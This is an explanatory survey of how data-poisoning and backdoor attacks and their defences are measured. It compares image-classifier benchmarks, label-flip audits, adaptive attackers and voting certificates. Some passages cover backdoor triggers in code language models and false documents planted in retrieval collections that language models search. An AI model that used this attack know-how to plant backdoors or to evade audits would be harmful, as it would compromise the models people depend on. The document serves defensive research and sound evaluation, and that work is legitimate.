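An attacker can prepare for augmentation. When Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching, the attack always succeeded if the victim did not augment its images, and succeeded 32.5% of the time if it did. When the attacker applied random shifts, crops and flips while designing the poison, the success rate under augmentation rose to 91.25%. A low rate under augmentation may therefore only show that the attacker did not plan for it.

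**Unknown networks.** The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 18% of the time on a ResNet-18, but only 2% when the attacker had designed the poison on a different network. Success seems to depend on both the type of network and the attacker's knowledge of it. Attackers can prepare for an unknown network by designing the poison on several networks at once. In a test with 250 poisoned images out of 2,500, this raised feature collision's success on unknown networks from 17% to 69%, but lowered it on the known network from 93% to 79%.

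Flipping the target image left to right, a mild substitute for photographing the same object from a new position, reduced the success rate of feature collision to 7% and that of convex polytope to 40%. However, these victim models were trained without the random flips that help a model treat an image and its mirror image alike. The drop might be smaller for a victim trained with augmentation.

Both backdoor attacks succeeded more often with larger patches. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 20% of the time with a patch three pixels wide, 33% with five and 69% with eight. The clean-label backdoor succeeded 86%, 97% and 100% of the time at the same sizes. The patch's pattern can matter even more than its size. When the clean-label backdoor used the hidden-trigger backdoor's pattern, shrunk to three pixels, its success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

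**Class pairs.** Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticise earlier papers for testing only one pair of classes. They write that success rates "change dramatically" when the pairs are random, but their own figures show more modest changes. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair (planes to be classified as frogs) and 92% on random pairs. Convex polytope succeeded 83% of the time on its original pair and 88% on random ones, a difference no larger than its standard error. The original pairs were, if anything, slightly harder than average, so choosing them did not inflate the earlier results. Random pairs are still the better practice because success rates vary between targets.

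### The common benchmark

Changing one condition at a time shows how fragile each attack is, but the attacks still start from different test setups. The benchmark tests them all under the same rules: colour values may change by at most 8, the attacker receives a copy of one network, and every attack gets the same randomly drawn targets.

In the transfer columns below, the victim takes a pre-trained network and trains only a new last layer. White-box rates are for victims that use the same network as the attacker, and black-box rates are averages over two networks of other designs. In the from-scratch tests, the victim trains a whole network from random parameters. The from-scratch rates for CIFAR-10 are averages over three designs, one of which the attacker knows. All rates are percentages.

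| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10 transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet transfer, black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
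| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Bullseye polytope has the widest range of success rates. On CIFAR-10 it succeeds 85% of the time if the victim uses the same network as the attacker, 8.5% if the victim uses a different one, and 2.3% if the victim trains from scratch. This is probably because the attacker arranges the poisoned images around the target in the feature space of one network. If the victim keeps those features fixed and trains only the last layer, the arrangement stays intact. A different network places the same images elsewhere, and a network trained from scratch keeps moving them as it learns.

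By that reasoning, the attack should also fail when a model is trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, but it succeeds 44% of the time. The share of poisoned data also differs between the two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisons 1% of the training set in both scenarios. On TinyImageNet, the attacker poisons 250 images in both, which is 0.5% of the data used for transfer and 0.25% of the full dataset. But if all the poison comes from one class, as the benchmark paper describes, the attacker alters half of that class's 500 images, compared with a tenth of a class on CIFAR-10.

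The large share of one class is probably not the whole explanation. On TinyImageNet, Xu and colleagues used bullseye polytope with only 50 poisoned images, a tenth of a class, and it still succeeded about 62% of the time from scratch, averaged over their small groups of targets. The network design may also matter. The benchmark used a VGG16 on TinyImageNet, and Geiping and colleagues found that bullseye polytope's objective worked 78.75% of the time on a small six-layer network but 3.75% on a ResNet-18. However, they allowed twice as large a change to the colour values for the small network, which may explain some of the gap. The benchmark also recorded a success rate of just 1% on a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10.

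The ranking of the attacks changes from column to column. In white-box transfer, convex polytope beats feature collision by 11 points on CIFAR-10 but loses to it by 35 on TinyImageNet. When models are trained from scratch, Witches' Brew is far ahead of bullseye polytope on CIFAR-10 but behind it on TinyImageNet.

The evidence for that last reversal is weak, because the from-scratch tests on TinyImageNet had only 25 trials per attack. The rates of 44% and 32% represent 11 and 8 successes, and the 12-point gap between them has a standard error of about 14 points. But bullseye polytope's rise from 2.3% to 44% is far too large to be due to chance. In the black-box column for CIFAR-10, the best and worst attacks are only 3 points apart, which is too close to rank them.

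Some of the published figures also disagree with each other. On the benchmark's website, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues list feature collision at 32% for black-box transfer on TinyImageNet, but their paper lists it at 2%. The higher figure would make feature collision the strongest attack in that column instead of a failure. The website also lists the from-scratch network as VGG11 instead of VGG16. The paper's appendix repeats the CIFAR-10 transfer results with different numbers, such as 24% instead of 33% for convex polytope. The main table is more likely to be correct for these results, since the website and another experiment in the paper both match it.

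### Gradient matching at 45%, 79% and 90%

The success rate of gradient matching against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned, is 45% in the 2021 benchmark. It is 78.9% in the work by Xu and colleagues on how targets differ in difficulty (2025 to 2026), and 90% in a test of Geiping and colleagues' own. The dataset, network, poisoning rate and poison count are the same in all three. These conditions are not:

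| Condition | 2021 benchmark | Xu and colleagues | Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 45% | 78.9% | 90% |
| Largest change to a colour value | 8 | No number given | 16 |
| Passes through the training data | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Target images | 100, drawn at random | The first 100 test images of planes | 10, drawn at random |
| Labels the attacker wants | One per target | All nine wrong labels in turn | One per target |
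| Training runs per attack | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The benchmark cuts the learning rate after 100 and 150 passes, while Geiping and colleagues cut it after 14, 24 and 35. The benchmark also uses a weaker penalty on large parameters.

Chance cannot explain the gap between 45% and 78.9%, because the benchmark figure has a standard error of only 5 points. Running each attack eight times should not explain it either, since repetition makes the average more precise without raising it.

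The choice of planes probably does not explain the gap either, because planes seem harder to poison than other classes. Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest labels for each class, using images from the two extremes of difficulty. Even with the easiest label, attacks on planes succeeded 74% of the time, compared with at least 84% for every other class, so choosing planes should have made their overall rate lower than the benchmark's.

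Ordinary errors add very little. Suppose that an unpoisoned network gets a tenth of the planes wrong. Each of those planes hands the attacker one of the nine labels for free, so the share of free successes is

$$0.1\times\tfrac{1}{9}\approx 1.1\% .$$

The remaining possible explanations are the limit on colour changes, the length of training, other training settings, and any differences in how the researchers ran the attack. The published results do not isolate the effect of any of these. Geiping and colleagues' own test differs from the benchmark in both of the first two, with twice the limit and shorter training. Either difference could plausibly matter, because a smaller limit leaves the attacker less room to imitate the target's gradient, and longer training takes the network through more states that the attacker did not plan for.

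An experiment could settle much of this by attacking the same targets under limits of 8 and 16, with 40 and 200 training passes at each limit. If the rate depended mainly on the limit, the attacker's need to stay hidden would explain the gap. If it depended mainly on the number of passes, the 78.9% would partly reflect the victim's unusually short training.

Even rerunning the same attack on the same benchmark can give a different success rate. On MobileNetV2, a small network meant for phones, gradient matching had a success rate of 36% in Geiping and colleagues' run of the benchmark and 25% in the benchmark's own tables. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

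### A harder test, or a different attacker?

The designer of one of these attacks could object that the benchmark tests it against victims it was never meant for. Failure on an unknown network doesn't show that an attack fails on the known, pre-trained network it was designed for. Schwarzschild and colleagues reply that most of the differences between papers don't correspond to different threat models or goals, though they accept that the difference between transfer learning and training from scratch does.

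Their reply is convincing for choices the victim makes, such as the optimiser, augmentation and length of training, because an attacker who posts images on the web cannot control them. If an attack works only on victims that skip augmentation, its published rate overstates the danger to everyone who follows the standard practice of using it.

The objection is stronger when the test changes what the attacker knows. If a company downloads a public network and retrains its last layer, any attacker can download the same network, so bullseye polytope's 85% is a better guide to the company's risk than 8.5% or 2.3%. The mirrored target is a similar case, because an attacker can rely on exact pixels when uploading one particular image file, but not when trying to make a camera miss a car.

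How much the limit on colour changes matters depends on who might look at the data. Under the original conditions, feature collision could make a picture of a cat unrecognisable, so its 92% is not strictly a success rate for a clean-label attack, although the original paper called it one. The tighter limit tests that claim. The limit doesn't protect a developer who never looks at the images, and Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings evading automated detection may matter more than looking natural to a person.

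A single overall score would hide these differences. Bullseye polytope's success rates against the three victims, 85%, 8.5% and 2.3%, average about 32%, which is far from all three.

### Newer backdoors on four datasets

The 2021 benchmark dates from before many current attacks, but the same pattern appears in October 2026 in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, which tested ten backdoor attacks on four image datasets. These are success rates in per cent for five of them on a ResNet-18, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%:

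| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | 100 | 99.8 | 94.0 | 86.7 |
| DFST | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Narcissus | 98.9 | 33.1 | 99.0 | 13.6 |
| Grond | 76.6 | 43.5 | 74.3 | 1.8 |
| Adap-Patch | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

BadNets, the oldest of these attacks, and DFST both hold up well everywhere, but DFST gives the attacker more control over the victim's training than data poisoning alone. Narcissus and Grond are clean-label attacks, and Adap-Patch is designed to keep poisoned images from standing out in the network's internal features. All three are constrained by the need to stay hidden, and their rates depend much more on the dataset. For example, Narcissus would look almost as strong as BadNets if it were tested only on CIFAR-10.

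Part of the variation comes from dataset size. Imagenette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet, has about 9,500 training images in its standard version, so a 0.3% poisoning rate means fewer than 30 poisoned images. At 5%, Narcissus reached an attack success rate of 86.1% on Imagenette. A higher poisoning rate does not always make an attack more successful. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch succeeded 92.2% of the time at 0.3% and only 30.1% at 5%.

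The number of classes does not explain the pattern either. Narcissus did much better on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on CIFAR-100, which has 100. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) does attribute its attack's relatively low success rate of 39.91% on a dataset of car models to the dataset's 196 classes, on the grounds that so many classes are inherently harder to attack.

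Some developers now add AI-generated images to their training sets. In the same paper's tests, this made most of the older clean-label backdoors less effective on average. One of them, COMBAT, lost 14.84%. The paper's own attack was designed with generated images in mind, and its success rate mostly stayed above 70%, even on networks the attacker had not used. As with random flips and crops, the attacks that became less effective were those not designed for the augmentation.

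Newer network designs also change the results. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* repeated its CIFAR-10 tests on ViT-Small, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. The success rates of WaNet and BppAttack, two attacks with nearly invisible triggers, dropped substantially. According to the paper, its results should not be read as a ranking, because its attackers have different kinds of access.

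### Training settings that papers leave out

Settings that a paper may not report, such as batch size, can affect the success rate as much as the dataset or network. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, studied models that write short descriptions of program code. The attacker wants the model to give a fixed false description whenever the code contains a certain useless line. With 0.05% of the data poisoned, the attack on one model, CodeT5, succeeded more than 30% of the time when the model trained on one example at a time, and never with larger batches. An influential earlier paper on such attacks did not report its batch size.

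Batch size alone would not be enough to predict the result, because increasing it can raise or lower attack success. When Clarke and colleagues hid German in lists of numbers, small batches prevented the backdoor from forming and larger ones allowed it. The effect possibly varies because smaller batches mean more updates but fewer poisoned examples per update, and backdoors may differ in which of these matters more.

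Attack success also depends on the learning rate. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) examined models that many participants train together. For a simple attack that relabels part of the data, it reports that raising the honest participants' learning rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the highest backdoor success rate by 13 points and shortened the time the backdoor lasted by up to 79.8%. A rate of 0.2 already improved resistance significantly, with about the same accuracy on the normal task as 0.05. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, however, a lower learning rate made the attacker's task harder. This is presumably because honest participants with a high learning rate overwrite the attacker's contribution in federated training, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning the same learning rate applies to clean and poisoned examples.

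Programming mistakes can also affect rates. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for the same kind of shared training, found that most attack implementations add the trigger after the software has rescaled the pixel values, but a real attacker has to add it to the original image. For example, if the software subtracts 0.5 from each brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and divides by 0.25, white becomes 2. No image file could contain a trigger pixel with a rescaled value of 3, because it would be brighter than white.

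Shared benchmark software prevents some of these problems, but it can also spread a hidden difference in training settings to everyone who uses it. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) examined BackdoorBench, a public benchmark with 16 backdoor attacks. Most of its victim models train for 100 passes through the training data with a learning rate that gradually falls. For WaNet, BppAttack and Input-Aware, the settings schedule the first cut for pass 100, when training is already over, so the learning rate never falls. These settings came from much longer training runs, which the benchmark shortened without rescheduling the cuts.

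To measure the effect, they trained networks with at most ten poisoned images, too few to implant a backdoor. Clean accuracy was 91.50% under WaNet's original settings and 94.18% with the gradual schedule. Giving BadNets the faulty schedule lowered its clean accuracy from 93.71% to 91.09%. The three attacks with the faulty schedule had the lowest clean accuracies in 30 of 31 public comparisons on the two CIFAR datasets at poisoning rates of up to 5%. Those low accuracies are not necessarily damage done by the poison, because networks with almost no poison lose more than two and a half points under the same schedule.

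## What does a success rate measured against a defence show?

A success rate measured against a defence shows how one attack did against that defence, and the attack was usually not designed with the defence in mind. An attacker who knows the defence may do better. Some defences can also lower the rate by deleting good data or ruining the model's accuracy. Certificates are mathematical guarantees that cover every attack within a budget, but so far only for small budgets and special kinds of model.

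### Before, during or after training

Defenders can filter poisoned examples out of the data before training. They can use robust training, which limits how much a few examples can influence the model. Or they can repair a trained model, for instance by fine-tuning it on clean data or removing the neurons that respond to the trigger.

The boundaries between these stages are loose. Some filters look for the poison inside a model that has already trained on it. *SoK*, the 2025 study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, counts one of these filters as a defence during training. Nearly 60% of the 183 defence papers it covers deal with finished models, 33% deal with training, and fewer than 5% deal with the data beforehand or combine several stages.

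Every kind of defence needs four figures: the attack success rate and the clean accuracy, each with and without the defence. The rest depends on the kind:

| Defence | What to compare | Cost to report | Knowledge that can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Models trained on all the data and on what is left | Examples deleted, and how many were clean | The poison count, the attacker's target class, a trusted clean sample |
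| Robust training | Ordinary and robust training on the same poisoned data | Extra training time | The attack, if the defender tuned the settings on it |
| Repair | The same model before and after | Clean examples and time used | A trusted clean sample, or the fact that there is a backdoor |

Clean accuracy measured with the defence but without any attack is also useful. Most defenders do not know whether anyone has poisoned their data, so they use the defence and accept any accuracy it loses either way.

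An older comparison shows why the undefended rate has to be there. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) tested two filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, beside two forms of robust training. Mixup blends pairs of training images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. These are the success rates of two single-target attacks:

| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Mixup | CutMix |
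|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Feature collision | 80% | 70% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex polytope | 95% | 90% | 75% | 70% | 50% |

The attack succeeded 70% of the time against spectral signatures and 80% of the time with no defence, so most of the failures under the filter would have happened anyway. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the fall from 80% to 70% is a difference of two trials and could easily be chance, unlike the fall from 80% to 5%. Mixup looks excellent against one attack and mediocre against the other.

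A defence can lower the success rate without making the model give the right answer again. If a repaired model classifies triggered images of trucks as frogs instead of deer, the attack has failed but the trucks are still misclassified. *BackdoorBench*, a 2022 benchmark by Wu, Chen and colleagues, therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. The success rate and robust accuracy can add up to at most 100%. After a defence, their sum was mostly close to 100% on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of traffic signs, so inputs that the model no longer put in the attacker's class were usually classified correctly. The sum was mostly well below 100% on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have many more classes.

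### What it cost to find 1,500 wrong labels

Dey and Islam evaluated a filter this way. Their attacker uses FLIP, the label-only backdoor, to change 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels. The defender sees only the images and labels, has no trusted sample, and does not know how many labels were changed or which classes are involved. The defender deletes suspicious examples once, then trains a new network on the rest.

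They compared two filters. SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues recommended against their own attack, trains a network on the poisoned data and looks for statistical outliers among its internal features, class by class. The alternative is an audit that never uses a network trained on the suspect labels. It takes its features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, and averages them within each class to get a "prototype" of that class. Let $s_c$ be the similarity between an image's features and the prototype of class $c$ (their inner product), and let $y$ be the image's given label. The suspicion score is

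$$\text{suspicion}=\max_c s_c-s_y .$$

The score is zero if the image most resembles its own class, and positive if another class fits better. Wrong labels distort the prototypes too, so the audit recalculates each prototype after dropping the 20% of images in its class that are furthest from it.

These are the averages over three training runs:

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
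|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trucks to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks to deer, prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs to cats, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs to cats, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs to cats, prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

On trucks, both filters bring the attack down almost to its baseline rate of 0.1%, so the success rates alone hardly separate them. The deletions do. Of SPECTRE's 10,000 deletions, 8,555 were correctly labelled images. To catch 90% of the flipped labels, the prototype audit needs to delete only 1,419 images, 69 of them clean. (A real defender could not stop at exactly 90%, because that requires knowing which labels are wrong.)

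The attack on dogs is harder to defend against. With the 6.1% baseline subtracted, about a fifth of the attack's effect survives the prototype audit and about half survives SPECTRE. SPECTRE finds fewer than 90% of these flips even if it deletes half of every class.

The comparison depends on whether SPECTRE is given the class the attacker is targeting. If it is, it catches 83% of the dog flips and deletes 1,739 clean images, not far from the prototype audit, which catches 90% and deletes 2,082. The comparison also depends on how the defender divides the deletions among classes. Dey and Islam first had SPECTRE delete the 2,728 most suspicious images overall, which caught 23% of the flips. SPECTRE's scores are only comparable within a class, so most of the deletions had gone to the wrong classes. Deleting the same number from the right class would have caught 80%. A new defence can easily look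 better than an old one if the people testing them set up the old one badly. Dey and Islam checked their setup against the original FLIP paper, and their SPECTRE result on trucks is close to the 1.7% success and 91.5% clean accuracy reported there.

To find out where the difference comes from, Dey and Islam ran the same simple test on different sets of features. The test counts how many of an image's 20 most similar images have a different label. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. For the dog labels, the test scored 0.546 on the poisoned network's features, 0.967 on DINOv2's, and 0.995 on those of the same network trained on correct labels. The last is only a control, since a defender with correct labels needs no audit, but it shows that the network's features work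 well for this test when the training labels are correct. Training on the false labels moves the features of the mislabelled dogs in among those of the cats, so the dogs no longer stand out.

DINOv2 can sort CIFAR-10 images with 96.3% accuracy without any training on them, presumably because it learned from many similar pictures. It may not have this advantage on other datasets, and nobody has tested whether the audit works as well on medical scans or satellite images.

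**Why trucks were easy.** Before running any attack, Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class an attacker could relabel as another without the new label differing from the labels of most neighbours. The table shows that count beside the prototype audit's results.

| Attack | Images that could pass | Success, no defence | Success after the audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trucks to deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
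| Cars to trucks | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cats to dogs | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dogs to cats | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

If only trucks had been tested, the audit would have appeared to remove the backdoor. The other three pairs are among the four hardest of the 90 possible pairs, so the typical result probably lies between theirs and the result for trucks. When the count is above zero, it does not predict how much of the attack survives. Of the 29 pairs with a count of zero, only one has been tested.

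### A better detection score, a worse model

Researchers often judge filters by how well they detect poison, without retraining the model. Dey and Islam tested five audits, all using DINOv2 features. With each audit, they deleted the same number of images from the dog data and then retrained the network. AUPRC, a second detection score, gives more weight to the images ranked most suspicious.

| Audit | AUROC | AUPRC | Success after retraining |
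|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neighbours, counting labels | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbours, weighing similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |
| Prototypes | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Prototypes, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |

Confident Learning, an established method for finding wrong labels, has a better AUROC than the trimmed prototype audit, but the attack success rate after using it is 2.6 times as high. The two audits with the worst AUROC produce the two safest models.

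A short calculation explains how. There are 48,500 correctly labelled images, and the average number of them that an audit ranks above a flipped one is

$$(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\times 48{,}500 .$$

The average is about 1,990 for Confident Learning and 2,380 for the prototype audit. But an audit that puts most of the flips at the very top and a few far down can have a worse average than one that ranks every flip moderately high. The first audit still removes more of the poison, because the defender deletes only the top 2,728. AUPRC captures this difference better, and the prototype audits score much higher on it.

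Dey and Islam argue that even AUPRC can mislead, because weighing similarity improves both of the neighbour audit's scores but leaves a slightly worse model. The evidence for this is weaker. The same reversal appeared on trucks (11.4% against 8.6%), but these rates seem to come from single training runs, and the prototype audit's result on dogs varied by 2.5 points between runs, so a three-point gap could be chance. The gap between 67.3% and 25.7% is too large to be chance, and it is enough to support their advice to judge a filter by the model trained after filtering.

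### When the attacker knows the audit

The flips in those tests came from an attacker who ignored the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Dey and Islam gave their adaptive attacker the defender's scoring code, so that it could favour flips that would score as ordinary in the audit.

The prototype audit found 1.4% of the flips on dogs when the attacker was hiding from it. The neighbour-counting audit, which had done much worse in the fixed test, found 58.5% of the same flips. Its score can take only 21 values, which seems to help because small improvements in an attacker's choice of flips don't change the score.

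The obvious response is to audit with a method the attacker did not prepare for. In a further test, the defender deleted 5% of the data with either audit and retrained the network three times. These are the attack success rates on dogs:

| The attacker hides from | Defender uses prototypes | Defender uses neighbours |
|---|---:|---:|
| The prototype audit | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| The neighbour audit | 15.8% | 13.8% |

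Switching to the other audit did not help in either case. When the attacker hid from the prototype audit, the neighbour audit caught 45.0% of the flips and the prototype audit caught 28.4%, but the resulting models differed by only two points, which is within the noise. Beyond some level, catching more of the poison seems to make no further difference to the model.

The retrained models support a milder conclusion than the 1.4% does. Deleting data lowered the adaptive attacks' success by only 4 or 5 points, so without a defence they can't have succeeded much more than 29% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary attack. The attacker who evaded the prototype audit ended with a success rate of 24.2%, and the one who ignored it ended with 24.3%. On this evidence, the audit still protects the model, mainly by forcing the attacker to use weaker flips.

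A stronger attacker might change that, because the one tested could choose which labels to flip but not what to change them to, and did not repeat FLIP's main search to account for the audit. Dey and Islam therefore present the adaptive results as a minimum for what an informed attacker could achieve, and do not claim that the audit is robust.

### What a full grid offers

A paper that introduces a defence chooses which attacks to test it on. A benchmark that runs every attack against every defence takes that choice away. The 2022 version of *BackdoorBench* combined eight attacks with nine defences and with no defence, at five poisoning rates, on four datasets and five network designs:

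$$8\times(9+1)\times5\times4\times5=8{,}000 .$$

One surprise from this grid was that more poison can make an attack easier to stop. Anti-backdoor learning, one of the defences, relies on networks learning poisoned examples faster than clean ones. It sets aside the examples that the network learns first and later trains the network to forget them. Against a clean-label backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, all 500 examples it set aside were clean. With 10% poisoned, all 500 were poisoned. A paper that tested only one of these rates could have called the defence useless or excellent. (Wu and colleagues repeated the tests several times and found some fluctuation but similar trends.)

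The results also depended on the network design. Most of the defences failed to remove backdoors from two of the designs, while simple fine-tuning worked well on a third. Only the undefended column shows that some attacks failed on a fourth, EfficientNet-B3, even without a defence, so a low success rate there is not evidence that a defence worked. That network also had a clean accuracy of only 64.7% on CIFAR-10, because the benchmark trained every victim model without augmentation or other common improvements. This kept the comparison equal but made the victims unlike the models most developers train.

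*BackdoorBench* (2024) has a public leaderboard of all the attack-defence pairs its developers have tested.

*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is a similar benchmark for availability attacks. The attacks it tests make images useless for training by adding changes too small to see. People could use these attacks on their own photographs to stop others from training on them, so the "attacker" may be the person who needs protecting. Qin and colleagues note that earlier research had suggested such attacks were hard to counter, until new defences cast doubt on this. They conclude from their tests that existing attacks are clearly inadequate for protecting privacy.

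In a grid of attacks and defences, the result that matters depends on which side can choose last. Someone who has published a protected photograph cannot change it, while a company that wants to train on it can try one defence after another, so the protection is only as good as its result against the best defence. With backdoors, the defence is often public, and the attacker can pick whichever attack does best against it. Averaging over the defences in the first case, or over the attacks in the second, makes the protection or the defence look better than it is.

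A grid of existing attacks leaves out any attack that somebody would design after reading about the defence. In such a grid, the entries for trucks would be 0.2% for the prototype audit and 8.6% for the neighbour audit, with no sign that the prototype audit is easier to evade. To fill this gap, researchers need to design a new attack for each defence rather than add more old ones. This takes much more work, and the result depends on how hard they try to break the defence.

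### What defence papers leave out

According to *SoK*, about 58% of the 183 defence papers consider an adaptive attacker (roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Its introduction says researchers almost never test defences this way, which its own count contradicts. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST's handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes. None of the five most common attacks in these tests is newer than 2021.

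Papers often omit basic figures too. About 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report an attack success rate, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy. Many don't report the attack's success rate when the defence is absent. About 5% report how long the defence takes to run.

The study's own experiments show what a missing clean accuracy can hide. It ran 15 or so defences against five existing attacks, in more than 3,000 experiments. These are averages for five of the defences on CIFAR-100, with 0.5% of the data poisoned:

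| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIBD | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 12.6% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 65.1% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 64.6% |
| BadExpert | 66.8% | 81.0% |

AIBD has a perfect score on attack success rate, but it gets more than 96% of ordinary images wrong. On ImageNet-1K, Metasift was the only defence that worked, with an attack success rate of 1% or less and a clean accuracy of 66 to 80%. The others either let the attacks through or destroyed the model's accuracy, so this table does not show that Metasift is a bad defence.

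*SoK* used each defence's default settings throughout. This is fair in that no defence received special treatment, and a defender facing an unknown attack may have no better basis for choosing settings. But *SoK* acknowledges that it probably underestimates several defences, and a developer with a clean validation set would surely notice a clean accuracy of 3.5% and change something.

### Counting only the attacks that worked before

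Some studies measure a defence by the share of previously successful attacks that still succeed, so the denominator excludes attacks that had already failed. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the bypass rate and reports it beside the ordinary success rate. The paper's attacks plant false documents in a collection that a language model searches when it answers questions. They involve no training data, so they are not data poisoning as defined here, but the bypass rate can be calculated the same way for any defence.

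Two attacks tested on the same questions with the same filter had similar bypass rates, 68.6% and 71.5%, but their success rates with the filter were 20.1% and 56.5%. Without the filter, the first attack had worked on only 32.3% of the questions and the second on 88.0%.

The two measures can even rank attacks in opposite orders. Here is an example with invented counts, for two attacks that each try 200 targets:

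| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Succeed without the defence | 180 | 40 |
| Of these, still succeed with it | 90 | 32 |
| Succeed only with the defence | 6 | 4 |
| Bypass rate | 90 / 180 = 50% | 32 / 40 = 80% |
| Success rate with the defence | 96 / 200 = 48% | 36 / 200 = 18% |

B evades the defence more reliably, but A is far more dangerous to someone who uses it. The third row is there because a defence can also help an attack, for instance by deleting correct examples that had been protecting a target. The bypass rate never counts these cases. If $s_0$ is the success rate without the defence, $b$ the bypass rate, and $g$ the share of earlier failures that turn into successes, the rate with the defence is

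$$s_1=b\,s_0+g\,(1-s_0).$$

It therefore cannot be lower than $b\,s_0$ if both measures come from the same trials. The published figures do not fit this limit, since 71.5% of 88.0% is 62.9%, which is more than the 56.5% in the same table. The two measures presumably come from separate runs, in which the model did not always give the same answers.

When a defence rejects suspicious inputs, the success rate depends on whether the rejected inputs are counted. Suppose a filter rejects 900 of 1,000 triggered images and the backdoor works on 80 of the remaining 100. The success rate is 8% of all the images, or 80% of those that reached the model. The 8% rate is the better measure of the system's protection, while the 80% rate shows that the backdoor is intact.

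### A guarantee instead of a test

Unlike a success rate, a certificate guarantees that no attack within a given budget can change a particular prediction. For label poisoning, the budget is the number of labels an attacker can flip, and the guarantee covers every way of choosing them, including ways that nobody has thought of.

The easiest method to follow works by voting. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, describe a version from 2021. The defender splits the training set into $k$ parts by a rule that ignores the labels, trains a separate model on each part, and lets the models vote. Each label belongs to one part, so a flip can change at most one vote. If class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, no set of $r$ flips can change the outcome as long as

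$$r\le\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

The gap is divided by two because each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows it by two. The indicator accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower number. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 models vote "truck" (class 9) and 200 vote "deer" (class 4). The prediction is safe against $\lfloor(700-201)/2\rfloor=249$ flips. 250 flips could tie the vote at 450 each, and "deer" would win.

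With 1,000 parts, this method has a *certified accuracy* of 50% on CIFAR-10 against 392 label flips, meaning that half of the test images get a correct prediction that no 392 flips could change. But the guarantee requires each model to learn from the labels of only about 50 images. It also can't cover more than 500 flips, half the number of models, and FLIP usually uses 1,500. The certificate applies to one input at a time, so to rule out a label-only backdoor within the certified number of flips, the defender would have to calculate it on images with the trigger.

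The defence reduces clean accuracy much more on small datasets. When Gosch and colleagues tested it on Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers in seven classes, splitting the labels into 80 parts cut clean accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. They recovered much of the accuracy lost to such splitting by also training each model on labels it had predicted itself.

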